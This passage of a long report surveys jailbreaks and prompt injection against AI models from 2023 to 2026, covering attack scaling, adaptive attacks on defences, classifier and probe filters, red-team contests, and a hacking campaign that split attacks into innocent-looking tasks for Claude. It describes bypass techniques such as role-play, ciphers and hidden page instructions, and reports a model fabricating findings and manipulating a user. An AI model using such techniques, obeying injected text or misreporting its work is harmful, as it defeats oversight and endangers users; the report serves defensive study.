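| 10 | 20% (measured) | about 20% |
| 100 | 36% (measured) | about 27% |
| 1,000 | 49% (forecast) | about 27% |
| 10,000 | 59% (forecast) | about 27% |

The ban hardly changes the result of a ten-attempt test, but it stops the success rate from rising much further with more attempts. To make 10,000 attempts at one request, the attacker would need about 333 accounts. If each attempt costs one cent and each account costs $5, the attempts would cost $100 and the accounts about $1,700.

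An attacker who can get accounts for free would return to the original curve, and one who finds wording the classifier rarely flags would need far fewer accounts. The developer also has to avoid banning innocent people. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a regular user will reach three flags after about 3,000 messages, so the developer would need to let old flags expire or have someone review them before banning the account.

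### What the curves leave out

All these forecasts assume a fixed attack against a fixed defence. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, grader and set of requests. Attackers can change any of these. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a many-shot prompt alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. When Hughes and colleagues combined it with Best-of-N, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 for Best-of-N alone to 274, a drop that neither attack's own curve would have predicted.

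The curves also can't predict the next attack family, because researchers can't measure an attack until they know of it. In early 2023, 256 long examples would not have fitted into a typical prompt, so nobody could have plotted the many-shot curve. By early 2024, however, researchers had already studied the attack with a few examples, and context windows were growing quickly. Anthropic gave both as reasons to expect that others would soon discover many-shot jailbreaking if they hadn't already.

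## 2024 to early 2026: filters around the model raise the cost of attack

In 2024, researchers tried to fix the gaps in refusal training by changing how a model works internally. Circuit breakers train a model so that internal activity leading towards harmful text breaks down, which turns the answer into nonsense. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in the directions most likely to cause harmful behaviour, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. Neither method depends on recognising particular wording, so both offered some hope of stopping new kinds of attack.

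### Twelve defences meet attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breakers and 11 other defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or run a general search program such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence. Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results, keeping the best and using them to write more. The team had four ways to run the loop:

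- a gradient search similar to GCG
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising prompts
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
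|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a safety instruction found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | disrupts harmful internal activity | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
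| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | screen text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign let through 2% of fixed attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as few as 1%. But a defence that blocks known attacks may offer little protection against new ones. Image recognition researchers had found years earlier that training a model on attacks made it more robust only when a program kept generating new attacks against it throughout training.

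People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise companies to hire human red-teamers and tell them how the defence works.

The study is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests, because it tested only two defences, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, which is probably harder for a filter to detect. An injected instruction to delete a file can look like ordinary office work, whereas a weapons recipe has to contain recognisable technical content unless the attacker disguises it.

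The researchers also tested whether each defence could fail, but did not measure how much effort that would take. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and their search program had access to each detector's confidence score, which a company would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of protection, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

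### Written rules become a filter

In January 2025, Anthropic had published a defence meant mainly to make attacks take more effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aimed to stop people without expertise from getting reliable help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because non-experts would need consistently reliable answers and couldn't easily spot mistakes.

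The system starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed subjects help prevent false positives by showing the classifier where the boundary lies.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates these examples, rewords them and puts them into the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Developers had already used examples like these to address gaps in refusal training, but here the examples train a separate filter. Another program reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new jailbreaks, including very long prompts and conversations with several turns. Contractors supply ordinary harmless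 questions.

Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and is also trained to block attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. The output classifier estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for the filter to check a finished version.

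To train the output classifier, the researchers minimise

λ × L(text) + Σ L(y, pₜ), summed over every token position t.

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. L(y, pₜ) is large when that estimate is far from y. L(text) measures how badly the classifier predicts the text itself. Including L(text) keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability, and λ sets the weight of that term.

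Early in training, pₜ comes from the current token alone. The researchers gradually replace it with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter works in practice, where one estimate above the threshold ends the answer and later harmless text can't undo that.

Many-shot prompts and GCG suffixes may get past refusal training, but the harmful answer still has to pass the output classifier, so a strange or clever prompt matters less. Anthropic can update the system by editing the constitution and generating new examples. In tests, larger classifiers, more training data and a wider range of disguises generally improved detection.

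### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a two-month bug bounty. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 participated actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The often-quoted 3,000 hours is a cautious reading of that range.

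None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nine contained more than six answers that met that standard. None contained more than five answers as detailed as the unprotected model's.

The most successful participants mostly exploited the grader. Some reworded the questions so innocently that little of the original harm remained, while others got the model to give very long answers, which scored well because of their length. The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the surrounding software, which had released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

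The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed subjects and new thresholds. They tested it on roughly 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons.

| Measure | Claude alone | Claude with the practical classifiers |
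|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | baseline | 23.7% higher |

The increase in refusals was small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Covering more kinds of weapon also led to more refusals. A version of the improved system with the prototype's broader constitution refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

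The bug bounty was a good test by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, because participants knew the system's design, received feedback and had money at stake. But they attacked a system that nobody could have deployed. The practical version had been tested only against attacks fixed in advance, although some used new techniques or were designed specifically to evade classifiers.

A public challenge the following month supplied better evidence. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did after that. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

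The most successful approaches included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, so old kinds of attack still worked once people had adapted them to the filter. The challenge also gave attackers two advantages. Attackers could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only through difficult experiments. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those people found.

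Willison objected to the bug bounty's goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The Anthropic researchers' answer depends on how many steps a weapon requires. Across all reports, their best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps, with an independent 60% chance at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

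That calculation probably understates the risk. Real attackers can fill some gaps from textbooks, and a partial answer may be enough for an easy step. Willison's objection is even stronger for subjects where a single answer can do serious harm. Anthropic later began to count partial successes as well.

### The classifiers learn to read both sides

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, et al., 2026) described two ways around the original design. An attacker could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering it in pieces through harmless material and having the model put it together. An attacker could also have the model answer in metaphors or code words, which the output classifier had trouble recognizing as harmful because it couldn't see the prompt.

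These tricks often made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions when asked normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The size of the loss varied so much that the researchers expected attackers to find less damaging versions. Later work found that some jailbreaks barely reduce the performance of the strongest Claude models, which suggests the researchers were right.

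Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the prompt. This "exchange classifier" was better at recognising coded answers, but the system cost 50% more to run than the old one. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones. The system can tolerate many false alarms from this first classifier because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

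The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage, which takes even less computation. As Claude writes, it already produces large sets of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate of harmfulness. In an example using two of Google's open-weight models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

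A single word can raise a probe's score too much, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also give the most weight to the parts of a text that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores just because some of them lead to harmful answers.

In normal use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

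Red-teamers attacked all four designs. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Added computing cost (old system = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
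| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in how much extra computing the system needs. Anthropic puts this at roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the first practical version. It also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that fall came before the change of design, since the old design in this table already had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

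The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is weaker, because red-teamers found so few serious jailbreaks in any version. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7. Even if the final system were no better, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Even this comparison is approximate, because Anthropic changed the bounty and the questions between some of the tests.

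The time needed for a complete success also seems to have risen. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the old system to answer all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. In about 1,736 hours of work on the final system, they found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours, but none that got it to answer all eight questions.

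A bounty may still miss attacks that the best attackers can find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that got past both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop, and the institute ran it against OpenAI's classifier from accounts that were exempt from bans.

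### OpenAI's rules and monitors

OpenAI also used written rules, but taught them to the model itself. Its method, deliberative alignment, teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to consider them before it answers. In principle, this should help with disguised requests, because the model can work out what a user is asking for and then apply the relevant rule. But a model can recognise a dangerous request and still answer it, as the early reasoning model o1-preview had sometimes done with past-tense questions.

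OpenAI therefore added monitors outside the model. For biology, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns the subject, and a second monitor that uses more compute examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt instead. OpenAI's first check is simpler, but its second monitor has to process every biology conversation, including those from honest biologists.

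OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested these safeguards from May to August 2025, before and during the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would try again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave them versions of the model with some safeguards removed, let them read the monitor's reasoning, and switched off account bans.

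The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI used some of their universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors. Other reports revealed mistakes in how OpenAI had connected the parts of its products, so harmful material could get in or out without reaching a monitor. Anthropic's 128-token fault was a similar problem, and retraining a classifier would not have fixed either one.

AISI concluded that the full system had become much stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. That is plausible, but bans were switched off for the testers, so they did not have to evade them. An attacker with many accounts might last longer.

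### Ten minutes or seven hours

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also compares safeguards by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found one in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The report and the talk by Davies show that the time required varied greatly.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
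|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Different subjects on the same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

An expert used an already public attack on the first model in the top row, but the second model required a new one. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

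The institute credits developers' investment in safeguards for the improvement. The middle row is the best evidence for this, because the model's general ability is the same in both cases but biology took about 30 times as long. Developers had built monitors specifically for biology and left other subjects with less protection. Even within a protected subject, some harmful requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

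Investment may not explain the whole difference, since some subjects are easier to protect. AISI notes that a filter can be stricter where requests have few legitimate uses. It can block detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without affecting many legitimate users, but questions about finding weaknesses in software come from defenders as well as criminals.

AISI also compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks in a public competition on AI agents. Models with higher scores resisted attacks slightly better, but the scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). That effect was small compared with the 40-fold difference in the top row. Davies says people once expected smarter models to see through jailbreaks.

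A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor has not kept up with it, as Wei and colleagues warned in 2023. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between a target's capability and its resistance than AISI did, but their attackers were AI models, which could be less capable than the target. AISI's data came from people, who could change their methods freely.

Open-weight models have improved least, because anyone who downloads one can switch off its monitors and cheaply train away its refusals. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help, because a model cannot reproduce information it was never trained on. AISI calls the evidence for this early, and it is unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful knowledge without losing useful knowledge.

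If experts can break every system, the main benefit of better safeguards may be delay. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so poorly protected models will eventually match today's leading ones. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare before then.

### Is expert time really rising?

The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure compares only two models, which AISI did not name, though the wording suggests a general trend. If the two models came from different developers, much of the gap could reflect which developer had invested more, since recent models from different developers already differed by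 a factor of ten.

The two times also measure different tasks. AISI's team took ten minutes to find and apply a public attack on the earlier model, but seven hours to invent a new one for the later model. If nobody had published the first attack, the earlier model might also have taken hours. On the other hand, the team had six more months of experience when it attacked the later model, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is more careful than the press release, and says that expert time is rising only for certain models and certain kinds of request.

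The 2026 figures concern cyberattacks, so they don't extend the biology comparison. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

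Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes it took to jailbreak one earlier model on subjects other than biology. So OpenAI may have extended serious protection to cover requests for help with cyberattacks, though it is unclear which subjects the earlier figure covered.

Expert hours also become harder to compare as the experts' tools improve. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team using its own algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts. An hour with such a tool can cover far more attempts than an hour of typing, so a system that still takes six hours to break may be considerably stronger than an earlier one that took the same time.

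Developers have also automated their own searches for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time (about 80 years on one chip) to look for universal jailbreaks. Yet the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's account, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

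## 2023 to 2026: attacks reach models through tools and agents

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to work through a task in several steps. Tools make attacks more dangerous because an agent can send money or delete files itself, while a chatbot only produces text that someone has to act on. The AI Security Institute found that people were increasingly trusting agents with high-stakes jobs such as transferring assets.

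Tools also create many more openings for prompt injection, because an agent reads web pages, emails and code that strangers wrote. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this agent hijacking. Security researchers call prompt injection "indirect" when the malicious instructions are in material the model reads, and "direct" when the user types them. Direct prompt injection is often the same thing as a jailbreak.

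### What researchers foresaw in February 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), before agents were common. They compared letting a model read an untrusted page to running a stranger's program, because a model can't reliably tell instructions from data.

The researchers built a mock assistant with search, email, an address book and a memory before companies had released similar products. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in invisible comments on web pages stored on their own computers. The table lists the main threats they foresaw and how they demonstrated each one.

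| Threat | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Data theft | Bing Chat coaxed a user posing as a journalist into giving a name, then offered a link that would pass it to the attacker |
| Fraud | Bing Chat announced a gift card that the user could claim by verifying an account |
| Worms | The mock assistant forwarded the malicious email to the user's contacts |
| Lasting infection | An instruction saved in the assistant's memory took effect again in a later session |
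| Remote control | The assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server |
| Manipulated answers | Bing Chat denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Sabotage | Bing Chat ran pointless background tasks until it timed out |

The researchers also expected attackers to hide instructions in images and to spread them from one agent to another. They thought more autonomous models would make attacks easier, since an attacker could give the model a goal and leave the details to it. Bing Chat already worked this way to some extent. In the journalist conversation, its only instruction was to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and it generated the approach itself.

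These were demonstrations, and the team did not measure success rates. Its attacks on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, were much less effective in larger projects, but many of the prompts worked on the first try, even with spelling mistakes. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed a jailbreak, yet it followed similar text on a web page, apparently because Microsoft's filter checked only what users typed.

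At least one of the threats later appeared in a major product. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a user's data without the user doing anything. The flaw's official identifier dates from 2025. Greshake and colleagues had said they wanted to test the same product but couldn't get access to it.

### 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents

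By 2025 there were enough agents to measure the problem. From 8 March to 6 April, the security company Gray Swan held a public contest sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers, with about $170,000 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 leading models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings with explicit rules. In one, the attacker had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though the agent had information that its user was 14.

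More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every kind of task. Hidden instructions worked far more often than typed ones.

| What the agent did wrong | Typed by the user | Hidden in material the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a harmful objective | 7.0% | no figure |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
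| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are much higher than the raw totals suggest, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The difference is probably because the paper defines success per session, and a session can contain many attempts. Participants chose which route to try, so the comparison isn't controlled, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap for prohibited actions. Refusal training mostly targets harmful requests from the user, so it may protect less against instructions hidden in other material the model reads.

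The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks after a single attempt, and most models broke them in nearly all the tasks within ten attempts. An attacker without tested attacks would succeed less often, because these had already worked on at least one model.

Many attacks written for one model also worked on others. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% transferred. Attacks that beat the most resistant models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template with a blank for the harmful task succeeded on 58% of the tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but did not resist attacks correspondingly better.

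*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which made the attacker's job harder. An attack usually counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final message gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, attackers had to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

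Those figures don't show an improvement on 2025, because the scenarios, scoring and models had all changed. They may also overstate the danger, because attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed. A stranger planting text on a website usually wouldn't know either.

Attacks again transferred unevenly between models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on open models and used them against closed ones. That shortcut is now less reliable, because an attacker who practises on a weak model may now learn little about how to attack the strongest.

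The most widely reusable attack was role-play, an old technique, planted in a document. The text falsely described the conversation as taking place in a simulation with its own control panel, and the attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

Tools also help attackers who use the model directly. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

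The hackers used two techniques to get past Claude's refusals. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. They also built a system in which Claude divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to other copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copy doing it couldn't see the wider purpose.

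Unlike DAN's users, who had given the model a character to play, these hackers played one themselves. Their cover story was hard to check because real security testers make the same requests with the same tools. The hackers relied mostly on open-source testing software, connected to Claude through a common standard for linking models to tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

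Anthropic says the campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but does not specify which signal did so. No single refusal had stopped the campaign. At its peak, the system sent several requests per second, far too many for a person to send by hand. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

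This is Anthropic's own account, and it covers only what the company could see of Claude's use. It is still good evidence that a safeguard that judges requests one at a time can miss a harmful task, even if it judges each request reasonably.

### Defences built for agents

One approach is to train the model to put the developer's rules and the user's wishes above any instructions it finds in a document. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Marking the untrusted text in the prompt takes less effort, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always get past it.

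Another option is to filter instructions out of the material before the agent reads it. Greshake and colleagues warned that a simple filter may fail to decode a disguised instruction, while a filter advanced enough to decode it might follow it.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Rome. The agent could plan its steps before opening any website, and a second model with no tools could read the pages and return only prices. A planted instruction might then falsify a price but couldn't order a bank transfer. However, such an agent can't easily change its plan in response to what it reads, and that ability is much of the reason for using an agent.

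Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when an attack fools the model. An agent that can read email but has no way to send anything out cannot forward secrets to a stranger. After a test in which 6,000 attempts failed, Willison (2026) thinks training has made injections much harder. He still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, and notes that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

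Agents can also ask the user to confirm a risky step. This depends on the user understanding the request, and people who see many requests may start approving them automatically. Checking afterwards is no easier, since the final message can hide the attack and, as Dziemian and colleagues note, the full log is usually too long to inspect. Confirmation is useless if the user is the attacker, as in the espionage campaign, where the hackers themselves approved each step.

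That leaves monitoring whole sessions and accounts, which can connect tasks that look innocent on their own. OpenAI combines refusals with classifiers and later analysis to find and disrupt abusers. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, similar to Anthropic's probes.

Some of these outer layers protect much better than others. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

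### Results for the models of 2026

Most current figures come from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models. The first row of the table comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the next three come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT-5.6 figure is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the GPT-6 figure follows from the score Cross reports.

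| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% on average |
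| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87% |

Resistance has clearly improved within each company's tests, but the rows can't be used to rank the two companies. The first row may not be comparable even with the later Claude results, because Gray Swan has more than one benchmark. VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures as of about mid-2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one, and Google for none, while Meta had a score on a public benchmark.

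The first row also shows why the number of attempts still matters. As with repeated jailbreaks, the attacks' success rate rises more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance of working. But 63% is still a poor result for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages.

Opus 5's zero failures in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that puts the same model into a different product can't assume the same protection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

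OpenAI's figures are even better for direct attacks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed only about 0.05% of the time. But GPT-Red wrote those attacks, and OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's injections. That training should make the model resist GPT-Red well, so the figure is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

Results from outside the developers are less reassuring. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, which sells AI security and so has an interest in finding problems. Even so, the result shows how strongly a failure rate depends on who designs the scenarios.

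Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded on 2.8% of them. Nearly 1,200 people, about a quarter of the participants, broke at least one model. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These headline figures do not separate prompt injection from jailbreaks.

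Progress has been less even against malicious users than against injections. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5. But of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped with legitimate and ambiguous security work most often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The espionage group had exploited the same trade-off by posing as security testers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

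### Did attacks move, or spread?

Nobody has published a count of real attacks by route, so it is impossible to check whether text jailbreaks have become rarer. They should have become rarer or stopped working if attacks had "moved" from chat to tools, as people often say. Contests are a poor substitute for a count because participants attack whatever the organisers pay for.

The second part is easier to test, and it is mostly false. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo's success rate at jailbreaking GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it used multi-turn conversations. Conley and Chang (2026) likewise warn in *Proprietary Problems* that single-message tests of closed models are misleading, since adding multi-turn attacks changed which models looked safest. In July 2026, FAR.AI was still measuring what it costs to jailbreak leading models into helping with chemical, biological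 and cyber attacks. Text jailbreaks have become harder on the best-protected subjects, and single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra now succeed only 1.4% of the time on Gray Swan's tracker. But the classifiers described earlier explain this better than a loss of interest among attackers does.

The techniques did not change much either. Attackers reused methods that had worked in chat wherever a model would read text. Greshake and colleagues hid an injection in Base64 in 2023, the most reusable attack of the 2026 contest used a simulation, and the espionage campaign began with a false identity.

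Tools therefore exposed models to attacks by strangers as well as by users. Defending against one does little to prevent the other, because restricted permissions can contain an agent that a stranger has hijacked, but a malicious user can grant the agent whatever permissions the job requires.

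## May to December 2026: governments and companies begin to price and grade jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models because of a jailbreak. At the time, the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Over the next six months, outside researchers began publishing what it cost to jailbreak particular models, and companies drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks.

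### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. The difference mattered because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

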